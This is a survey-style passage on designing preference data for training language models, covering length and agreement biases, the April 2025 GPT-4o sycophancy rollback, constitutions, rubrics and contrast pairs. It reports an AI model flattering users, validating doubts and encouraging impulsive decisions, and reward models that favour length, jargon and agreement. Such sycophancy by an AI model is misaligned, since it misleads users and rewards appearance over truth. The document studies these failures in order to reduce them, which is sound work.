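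These figures overstate the bias, because some of the longer responses were better. When Ferrara and colleagues estimated quality and bias together, the odds attributable to length alone fell to roughly 2 to 1. Even that estimate depends on an assumption, because they prove that if every labeller favours length by the same amount, no number of votes can distinguish this shared bias from length genuinely making responses better. In the worked example, 100 diverging pairs can establish that w₂ is about 0.17, but someone still has to decide whether length should count for that much, which Ferrara and colleagues call a normative decision.

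MultiPref's labellers favoured longer answers, and DPO on their labels lengthened a small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words) and a larger model's from 310 to 378. The labellers favoured formatting just as strongly, but the models' formatting hardly changed, so a skew in the labels does not reliably predict how the trained model will behave.

Other measurements vary in size but mostly point in the same direction. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest tendency for people to choose longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training greatly amplifies a slight skew. Treating length as pure bias can also do harm. In work by Bu and colleagues, which the same paper cites, balancing the data by length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

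### Agreement with the user

Agreement is harder to measure than length because it is often appropriate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for agreement in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, which gathers judgements from people in five countries to capture differences in values. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made a claim, which left about 42,000. An AI grader then judged whether each claim was valid and rated each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 examples that three researchers also judged, the grader matched their majority verdict 92% of the time.

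The table shows how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

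The effect is weak overall, and the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data does not support the simple explanation that people teach models flattery because they generally prefer it. However, the Chatbot Arena figure is large for invalid moral claims, where the user needed correcting. The overall gap on Chatbot Arena also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

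*ELEPHANT* (2025) found a similarly mixed pattern in 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. Preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that labellers can create a problem even when they reward agreement for good reasons. If most users' claims are valid, agreeing usually coincides with being right in the data, and a model may learn to value agreement in general. The same problem arises with length in the worked example. The team didn't train any models on the three datasets, so the study does not establish how much sycophancy these labels would produce.

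### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when developers give more weight to users' approval. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI responded on Sunday 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

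In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models with several reward signals at once, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company considered these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that they can favour agreeable responses. It believed the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

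Most of the checks before release missed the problem. The new model did well on standard tests, and the users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial could miss the same problem as the new reward signal. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

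The OpenAI case is limited evidence about the ratings themselves. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and did not publish a comparison with and without the new rating signal. It described its explanation as an early assessment. A thumbs-up also rates a single response rather than comparing two. Still, a very large supply of ratings from ordinary use did not reveal that the model had become too agreeable.

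### When larger and more varied data is enough

Defenders of volume can reply that these problems come from narrow data. Millions of people asking about different things will eventually produce brief corrections, long errors and every other combination without anyone having to write them deliberately. If only 5% of a million ordinary pairs separate correctness from length, that still gives 50,000 such pairs, and 100 labels were enough in the worked example. WorldPM's steady gains on tests of well-written but flawed responses are consistent with this reply.

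The reply holds when the additional data contains enough pairs that separate the relevant features, when labellers judge those pairs correctly, and when the reward model can detect the feature that matters. Covering varied subjects is not enough. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on general instructions. SHP, a collection of Reddit votes, had over four times the connectivity of HH-RLHF for this test, and the model trained on it reached 78% accuracy, against 74% for the HH-RLHF model. The most accurate model, at 82%, was trained on data from the same source as the test. That data had lower connectivity than SHP, but the model did better because its scores separated good responses from bad ones more widely.

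Collecting more data from the same source helps least when a combination of traits is missing for a systematic reason. If models rarely contradict users, they will produce few brief corrections for annotators to choose, however many conversations the developer samples.

As Moya and colleagues acknowledge, a leftover weight on length does no harm as long as length correlates with quality. But a policy rewarded for length during training can write longer answers without making them better, which makes the correlation weaker in its new responses than in the collected ones.

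Collecting by volume still has an advantage, because ordinary traffic can separate features missing from a designer's list. Moya and colleagues claim a similar advantage for varied ties, since equally good responses differ in many ways that nobody has listed. But someone has to judge that the responses are equally good, and Moya and colleagues agreed in the discussion below their post that ties cannot correct errors in the best judgement available.

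Correcting one named feature can also make another worse. Ferrara and colleagues applied an existing length penalty, at its published strength, to their smaller model. Answers shrank to 138 tokens, but 70% of them had formatting, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO.

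## Choosing and wording the dimensions

Designing data by dimension depends on having the right list of dimensions, as the length penalty that left out formatting showed. Developers can write the list from a theory or policy, infer it from preferences people have already expressed, or have a model write new criteria for every prompt.

### Starting from a written policy

DeepMind built Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, around 23 written rules. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues say they drew the rules from research on the harms of language models and from discussions with experts. Some rules dealt with threats, medical advice and pretending to be human. Participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule, then judged whether it had. These judgements trained a reward model that estimated the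 chance of a violation from the rule's text and the conversation. Ordinary overall comparisons trained a separate reward model. After training, participants could still get Sparrow to break a rule 8% of the time, about a third as often as with the model it started from.

The written policies behind today's chatbots are broader. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. When OpenAI published the first version in 2024, it said the document was meant to guide the researchers and trainers who produce human feedback. The October 2026 version, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says it is exploring training methods that would teach models why these principles matter.

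*Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) explains that Claude uses the constitution to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses, so Anthropic can turn the document into preference data without a human labeller.

Designers still have to turn a value such as honesty into a question that a labeller or an AI grader can answer. For the two responses about the Great Wall, "Does the response leave a false belief uncorrected?" favours the brief correction. "Does the response admit what it is unsure of?" is also a reasonable way to ask about honesty, but it might produce a tie because both responses sound certain.

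### One general principle or many specific ones

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tested how specific the wording needs to be. The researchers replaced human labels with labels from an AI grader that followed written principles. Principles aimed at particular faults, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, worked. The researchers then tried a single general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity".

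The largest models generalised from that one sentence. They became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, although the principle did not mention power. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms, and the researchers concluded that both kinds of principle are useful.

A general principle, such as choosing the response that is best for humanity, covers cases its writers did not anticipate, but it leaves the interpretation to the grader. The grader has to work out that a short correction of a false premise does more good than four friendly paragraphs. If it gets this wrong, the developer will find it hard to tell which part of the instruction failed. A specific rule, such as "Prefer the response that corrects a false premise", is much easier to check and correct, but it doesn't help the grader judge rude or unsafe answers.

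The 2023 graders were far weaker than today's, and recent policies rely more on the model's judgement. OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance in October 2026, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. Anthropic replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

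### Finding dimensions in existing preferences

People may care about things that no policy mentions. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find these things without guessing them in advance. The paper separates the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how the responses in each pair differ, from those its labels express. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the labels cannot show whether people like formality.

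The method has three steps.

1. **Find the differences.** An embedding model turns each response into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the results. This is a small network that has to rebuild each difference from a few active features. They allow 32 features for a dataset and about four active ones for a pair.
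2. **Name them.** For each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which it is strongly active and describes what separates the responses. A second model then applies that description to 300 other pairs, judging which response fits it better. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate with its actual values.
3. **Relate them to the labels.** For each feature that survives, they fit

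P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. A positive β means people tended to choose the response with more of the feature, after allowing for length.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. The table lists some of the features they found, with the average percentage-point change in a response's chance of winning for each.

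| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
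| Community Alignment | Gives actionable steps over advice about mindset | +17 | 15% |
| Reddit votes | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |

Sustainability had the largest effect in the table, though few designers would have thought to include it as a dimension. The first and third rows also show why pooling datasets is risky. Arena voters penalised refusals, while the HH-RLHF labellers preferred responses that refused harmful requests.

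Several checks suggest that the features are real. A simple model that predicted the labels from these features alone achieved about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance. Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of those explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers reviewed 47 predictive features and rated all of them interpretable and 41 helpful.

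The method could show that people like confident answers, but probably not that they like true ones, which matters for the Great Wall example. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness might dominate those labels and text embeddings are unlikely to capture it. A developer who wants a dimension for truthfulness therefore has to write one. The effects are also correlations, so people may have disliked something else about the responses that mentioned sustainability.

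*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025) compresses a set of preferences into a short list of written principles, which can reveal annotators' biases. Movva and colleagues report that their features outperform this earlier method. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) looks for readable features inside a reward model instead of in the data. One such feature correlated positively with human preferences and was active on text about privacy, respect and responsible communication.

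Researchers can also use a language model to guess why each labeller chose as they did. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, fixed five dimensions in advance: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Each has five sub-features, which for style are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. They gave GPT-4o a prompt, both responses and the label, and had it pick the sub-feature in each dimension that had most likely led to the choice. They did this for 10,000 pairs to estimate how often each sub-feature mattered.

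They wanted the estimate because repeated rounds of preference training push a model towards a few dominant features. In later rounds, they assigned sub-features to new prompts in the original proportions and put them into the model's instructions. This model did better on a standard test of chat quality than one trained without this step, and the length of its answers increased less.

The extraction is limited as a way of discovering dimensions, though, because it can only distribute the labels among 25 sub-features that someone had already chosen. It also has to assign a reason in every dimension, even if the labeller cared about only one. If a labeller chose the brief correction about the wall because it was true, GPT-4o would still have to pick a sub-feature of style, probably conciseness, and nothing in the data could show that this guess was wrong.

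### Writing criteria for each prompt

A fixed list of dimensions applies the same criteria to a poem and a tax question, so many rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for grading a response, are now specific to a single prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use such rubrics as the reward in reinforcement learning. Experts write them slowly, so developers increasingly use language models, which tend to produce too many criteria. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, found that most examples in an existing dataset had at least seven. Deleting some at random and retraining changed accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points.

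The researchers instead work out how two responses differ before writing any criteria. A large language model first selects the dimensions that matter for the prompt, such as logical consistency or safety. It then assesses each response on those dimensions, quoting the relevant words from the prompt and the response as evidence. It compares the two assessments and writes a short rubric that best explains why the preferred response won. Finally, a grader judges the pair again using only that rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the grader picks the other response.

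Liu and colleagues made rubrics for 3,000 pairs this way and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write its own rubrics. The table shows how accurately an untrained grader of the same size picked the preferred response on three tests of reward models.

| What the grader used | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
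| Rubric written in one step | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Rubric written after contrasting the responses | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

Most of the gain came from the contrast rather than from having a rubric. On RM-Bench, which includes many polished but wrong responses, a rubric written in one step was almost useless. On the hardest part of that test, the contrast-based rubrics brought accuracy to 81%, while the best conventional reward model in the comparison reached 54%. Training the grader on another 3,000 examples raised the overall average to 87.0.

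More data helped very little. A rubric writer trained on 1,000 examples averaged 85.6, and one trained on 12,000 averaged 86.0. The grader stopped improving at about 3,000 examples, although the researchers tried up to 20,000. These small training sets relied on a 235-billion-parameter model to write the training rubrics and on labels that earlier projects had already collected.

The rubric writer also sees both responses before it writes. In one example, a user asks for an executive summary of a company, and the responses are a compact paragraph and a long, heavily formatted report that breaks off in mid-sentence. Without a rubric, the grader judged the report comprehensive and chose it. The generated rubric required a complete summary "without being cut off mid-sentence", and the grader switched to the paragraph. That criterion would be hard to think of from the prompt alone. However, such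 a rubric partly describes the two responses it was written from, and may miss faults in a third.

The final filter keeps only rubrics that agree with the existing label. If labellers had preferred the lengthy agreement about the wall, the filter would keep a rubric that favoured it, perhaps one that rewarded detail and a friendly tone, and discard one that required a correction. Writing out the criteria lets people see such a preference but does not correct it.

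### When a reasonable rubric picks the wrong response

Researchers at Meta found that AI graders using a sensible-looking rubric can prefer machine-written text to expert writing every time (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Autoresearch*). They took good academic papers, removed one section from each, and had a model write a replacement of similar length. The graders then compared the replacement with the original.

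When the researchers asked only which section was better, the graders chose the machine's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writing and grading models. When the graders used a standard rubric, produced for each section with GPT-5.6's help, the machine's version scored higher in 100% of comparisons.

The criteria explain much of this. Early rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. A model can satisfy such a checklist by cramming the whole paper into its introduction, while a human expert loses marks for deliberately leaving most of that out. Similarly, in the Great Wall example, a rubric that gives points for the wall's dimensions, history and construction would favour the lengthy agreement, even though each item sounds reasonable.

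Li and colleagues therefore rewrote the instructions for producing rubrics. In each round, they showed a language model where the current rubrics had scored the machine above the expert, and the model proposed changes to widen the gap in the expert's favour. They told it to base these changes on differences in quality, not on superficial signs of machine writing, and limited the length of the instructions so that it could not just keep adding criteria.

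The new rubrics rewarded economy, careful selection and keeping to each section's purpose. Developing them took only 52 sections, from eight training papers and five held-out papers. On the held-out papers, the average score for experts' sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and the average for the machine's sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

The reversed verdict does not by itself prove that the human writers are better, because the researchers optimised the rubrics to make them win. Their method assumes that published expert writing is better than the model's. That is plausible for good papers, but no reader judged it pair by pair.

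*A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (Novaknown, 2026) reports only 38 human judgements of the finished system in the September work. Eighteen came from the researchers, who read sections written for their own papers without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred the model trained on the new rubrics to the same model before training by 16 to 2. Readers of short stories preferred the trained model by 19 to 1. These margins are large, but both comparisons are between two versions of one model, so they do not show that it writes as well as an expert. On Wikipedia articles, where human writing scored 10 on the rubrics, training raised the model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0.

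Rewording a criterion does not always have the effect a developer intends. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers that could partly predict AI graders' scores from the text of the rubrics, without seeing the responses. When they reversed individual criteria, the graders often did not change their decisions to match. A developer who changes "rewards detail" to "penalises detail" may therefore get much the same labels as before. Developers can check whether a grader is using a criterion by reversing it on a few pairs.

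### Who should choose

One reason to name dimensions is accountability. Anyone can read OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution and object to its contents. Community Alignment's annotators, by contrast, marked down responses that emphasised sustainability, and a reward model trained on their choices could learn to do the same without anyone having decided that it should. A developer working from a list of dimensions would have to write that criterion down and defend it.

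Defenders of overall comparisons reply that a list of dimensions gives its writers too much power. A developer's staff may not know what matters to a farmer or a nurse, whereas an overall comparison lets the labeller use any criterion, including one that would embarrass the developer. Movva and colleagues argue that fixing features in advance limits what anyone can discover, which matters more as preference data spreads into specialised fields.

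Annotators are free to choose only between the differences in the responses they see, and developers determine those differences when they decide how to generate the responses. In both Community Alignment and PRISM, another dataset about values, annotators were told to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses that were meant to reflect diverse values, so they differed more in substance.

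The public can also read in a published list that a model should be honest and caring without learning which questions the graders answered or what happened when honesty and care conflicted. Meta's rubrics were all meant to measure good writing, yet the winning section changed with the rubric.

Researchers also disagree about whose judgement should count. Li and colleagues argue that reward models trained on non-experts' rankings inherit the limits of those non-experts, and they use expert writing as the standard instead. This suits academic prose better than contested moral questions, where people may not agree on who the experts are. Glaese and colleagues thought a better set of rules for Sparrow would need input from both specialists and the people such systems affect.

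The two approaches can also work in sequence. Movva and colleagues used Arena's overall comparisons to find that voters punished refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A designer might have missed this dimension. The researchers judged the voters' preference harmful and relabelled the pairs concerned.

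## Writing prompts and response pairs that differ on a chosen dimension

A behavioural dimension affects training only if the data contains pairs whose labels depend on it. Ordinary traffic may contain few such pairs, so designers write the prompts, the responses or both.

### Prompts that test the behaviour

To build preference pairs that target sycophancy, the designer needs prompts where pleasing the user and answering well call for different responses. For example, a user might ask how wide the Great Wall must be to be visible from the Moon. The wall is not visible from there, so a sycophantic model might accept the premise, while an honest one would correct it. Most questions don't separate the two behaviours. Both models would give much the same answer if asked for the height of Everest, so a model would learn nothing about sycophancy from a pair built on that question.

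*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses different prompts for different faults. Ordinary questions from Chatbot Arena sufficed for length, list formatting and jargon, since almost any answer can have too much of these. For sycophancy, the team generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, because a vague answer to a scientific question is clearly bad.

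If the user is wrong in every prompt, the accurate response always contradicts the user, so the pairs confound accuracy with disagreement. The designer can separate the two by adding prompts in which the user is right. If a user writes that the Great Wall of China is thousands of kilometres long, for example, the preferred response agrees and the other disputes it. Length also needs to be balanced, with the accurate response longer in about half of the pairs.

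### Giving one model two opposed instructions

One way to get a preference pair without having anyone label it is to prompt the same model twice. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) added a short description in brackets just before the model's reply, asking for a harmless response the first time and a harmful one the second. The first response automatically counts as preferred. The two instructions should differ as much as possible in the behaviour they request and as little as possible in wording, because incidental differences in wording can cause unintended differences in the responses. Yang and colleagues found that keeping the wording similar often deserved more attention.

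This method holds the question and the model fixed, but the model writes each response from scratch, so length, tone and content can all vary. For example, it may write more when told to agree with the user about the wall than when told to correct them.

The usual alternative at the time was to sample two responses to the same plain prompt and have a model score them. Those responses were often about equally good, which made the labels noisy. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced the data, human judges rated the RLCD policy 5.9 for helpfulness on an eight-point scale, compared with 3.1 for the policy trained on scored pairs. When a 30-billion-parameter model produced the data, both policies got 4.5. On harmlessness, RLCD led by 5.6 to 3.4 with the smaller model's data and by 4.7 to 4.3 with the larger model's.

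Yang and colleagues also kept RLCD's responses but replaced the automatic labels with a model's scores. With the smaller model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the automatic labels 86% of the time for both harmlessness and helpfulness. With the larger model, the figures were 55% for harmlessness and 47% for helpfulness. The automatic label was therefore most useful when the grader was weak, and graders have improved greatly since. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) adds a scoring step to pairs of this kind, because a model may misunderstand its instruction and the supposedly better response may be worse.

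### Revising a response

Editing an existing response keeps more of the text fixed than writing two new ones. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) used this approach in CLAIR, a method from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They took a response from the policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had the stronger GPT-4-turbo improve it with as few changes as possible. They then labelled the revision as preferred and the original as rejected. In their example, the original response gives the number of Paris restaurants in a table of five as two, and the revision corrects this to three while keeping the outline of the answer.

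The team built three other datasets from the same 32,000 prompts for comparison. The table shows the average share of words the two responses had in common and the gain in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers. APO is the team's alternative to DPO. DPO only widens the gap between the two responses and can make both less probable, whereas APO lets the developer specify whether each should become more or less probable.

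| How the pairs were made | Words in common | Gain with DPO | Gain with the better form of APO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy's response and its revision | 43% | +0.6 | +7.7 |
| Two of the policy's responses, judged by GPT-4-turbo | 39% | +4.0 | +4.7 |
| Two responses from other models, already judged | 18% | +1.1 | +2.7 |
| Policy's response and a fresh one from GPT-4-turbo | 24% | −5.0 | −1.7 |

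The first and last rows both use GPT-4-turbo for the preferred response, so the strength of the writer cannot explain the difference between them. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute it to the many irrelevant ways a fresh response differs from the policy's. The revised pairs' lead over the policy's own judged responses is less certain, because each figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints and the lead was smaller on a later version of the test (6.0 against 5.4).

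CLAIR asked the reviser to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together, so its pairs do not isolate a single dimension. Even these minimal revisions shared fewer than half their words with the originals. The revision about restaurants also added an unnecessary remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A designer who wanted pairs about truthfulness would ask the reviser to correct the false claim about the wall without changing the length or tone, then check that the revision met both requirements.

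### Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used neither instructions nor editing to create the difference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO, using responses from a 3-billion-parameter model as preferred and responses from its 1.5-billion-parameter sibling as rejected. The policy's average over 11 standard tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the policy's original dataset, Tülu 3, gave 63.0, but that dataset used responses from much larger models and cost about $10,000 in GPT-4o labelling. The 3-billion-parameter model itself averaged only 57.5, so the policy had learned from the difference between the responses and become better than either model that wrote them.

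A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues shows this more directly. They started with a model that put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in each answer, then trained copies of it on responses with two or three headings.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Imitate responses with three | 4.4 |
| Prefer three over two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two over three | 1.1 |
| Prefer three over a different response with three | 6.1 |

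Imitation moved the model towards using three headings. Preference training pushed it far beyond anything in the data, until almost every word was a heading. A pair provides a direction without a stopping point, so a designer who rewards brevity also needs pairs in which a response that is too short loses.

Pairing responses from models of different sizes keeps the prompt and usually the model family fixed, but the responses can differ in accuracy, fluency, length, formatting and anything else that changes with size. This suits a developer who wants general improvement. It gives little control over a specific dimension such as sycophancy, since a larger model may be just as sycophantic as a smaller one.

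In 21 combinations of models, the gains grew with the difference in quality between the two responses until that difference reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Training the policy to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of 32- or 14-billion-parameter models from the same family made it worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was making good responses less probable, because both responses were far better than anything the policy could write.

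### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj and colleagues used contrast pairs first to measure what reward models had learned and then to retrain them. They studied five features that can make a response look better than it is: length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

GPT-4o made each test pair by answering a question and then rewriting the answer to exaggerate one feature. Comparing the original with the rewrite would be misleading, because rewriting changes other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE*, using film reviews full of typing errors. They asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel, and in one case the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the typing errors. When they had it rewrite the review again to restore the opening vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6.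 Comparing the two rewrites therefore correctly shows that the opening vowel had zero effect on the reward.

The correction works if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unrequested change in both directions, and if those changes add the same amount to the reward whichever feature is being tested. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this procedure, so each test pair matched a rewrite that exaggerated the feature with a second that toned it back down.

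They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority. Crowdworkers judged four of the features, and the researchers themselves judged vagueness. The team then tested four open reward models, all trained on the same public collection of about 80,000 pairs, and three language models acting as AI graders. It reported two rates:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated version.
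- **Miscalibration** is the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's.

The reward models disagreed with people on an average of 39.4% of pairs, a measure called miscalibration. They chose the longer version 60% of the time, while people chose it 34% of the time. They chose the version with more jargon 48% of the time, while people chose it 21% of the time. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for both jargon and vagueness. The models favoured structure most often, in 89.5% of pairs, but miscalibration there was low, at about 13%, because people liked structured answers just as much.

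The two kinds of model differed on sycophancy. The AI graders chose the more agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. A developer who used an AI grader to label ordinary responses to opinionated questions could therefore introduce more flattery than human labellers would.

The reward models apparently exaggerated these preferences, which were only mild in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. On the test pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

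For retraining, the team took existing pairs in which neither response had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. The team made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, and mixed in 250 ordinary examples for structure and jargon. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
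| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon were clearly larger than chance would produce. The reward models already favoured structure and sycophancy no more than people did, so training on pairs that penalised those features overcorrected. Measuring the skew first would have shown that these pairs were unnecessary for matching people's choices.

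That aim is doubtful for sycophancy. People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the measure counts a reward model as wrong whenever it ranks a pair differently from them. A developer who considers flattery a fault might welcome the change shown in the table as a slight deterioration.

The retraining pairs were also less carefully matched than the test pairs. GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected response, and only once, so a reward model could lower its loss by learning to give any GPT-4o rewrite a lower score. The preferred response was already preferred before the rewrite, so the two also differed in other ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the reward models but did not train a policy with them.

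### How far apart the responses should be

Developers often make preference pairs by sampling N responses, labelling the best as preferred and either the worst or a random one of the others as rejected. A pair is less likely to be mislabelled when its responses differ more in quality. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows what developers give up by widening that gap.

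Their cleanest result covers the case in which the rejected response is a separate random draw. The margin, meaning the gap that training aims for between the scores of a better response y and a worse one y′, then grows with N roughly as

N × ln(F(y) / F(y′))

where F is the share of the model's responses that are no better than the one in question. When the margin is large, the reward model can estimate both scores rather badly and still rank them correctly, so it needs fewer pairs. But a large N also concentrates the data on a few kinds of comparison. This lowers connectivity, the measure from the team's earlier paper of how well the collected pairs cover the differences that matter.

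Suppose a model gives four answers to the question about the wall, each equally often. From best to worst, they are a brief correction, a correction that misstates the wall's width, a noncommittal answer, and the lengthy agreement. A developer samples N answers, with repeats allowed, and pairs the best with the worst, discarding the batch if all its answers are the same.

| Comparison | Share of pairs, N = 2 | Share of pairs, N = 8 |
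| --- | --- | --- |
| Brief correction and lengthy agreement | 17% | 80% |
| Brief correction and noncommittal answer | 17% | 9% |
| Correction with wrong width and lengthy agreement | 17% | 9% |
| Brief correction and correction with wrong width | 17% | 0.4% |
| Correction with wrong width and noncommittal answer | 17% | 0.4% |
| Noncommittal answer and lengthy agreement | 17% | 0.4% |

With N at 8, only about 4 pairs in 1,000 compare the two corrections, but this comparison will matter most once the policy has stopped agreeing with the user and has to get its facts right. As N grows further, nearly every pair compares the best answer with the worst, and the two in the middle are almost never compared with anything. Their scores then depend on what the reward model infers from other prompts.

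The benefit of a larger N is a wider margin between the two corrections. If the rejected answer is a separate random draw, the formula behind the approximation gives a margin of 0.3 for N = 2 and 2.2 for N = 8. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce, and a small N with more pairs when labels are cheap.

Simulations supported both halves of this advice. A large N gave higher accuracy with few pairs, but with about 131,000 pairs, N = 2 was as much as 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On real prompts from UltraFeedback, a large N again helped when pairs were few, but a small N never did better than a large one. A small N still saved computation, since 8,192 pairs with N = 2 matched 2,048 pairs with N = 16 while requiring half as many generated responses.

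Designers can also change which responses they sample. The margin between two responses grows faster when more of the model's output falls between them in quality. For safety, Pukdee and colleagues recommend including many mediocre responses, which lie between harmful and acceptable ones. In their experiments, sampling more low-scoring responses made a safety reward model more accurate, while sampling more high-scoring ones made it considerably less accurate. For mathematics, they recommend including many solutions that are nearly right.

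These experiments stopped at the reward model, but Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, trained policies with DPO. They found that pairing the highest-scoring sample with the lowest worked less well as the number of samples grew. Rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the average score worked better than rejecting the lowest-scoring one. This fits the idea that extreme pairs leave out useful comparisons, although the worst samples may also be unusual in ways that add little to training.

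### When the pairs teach something else

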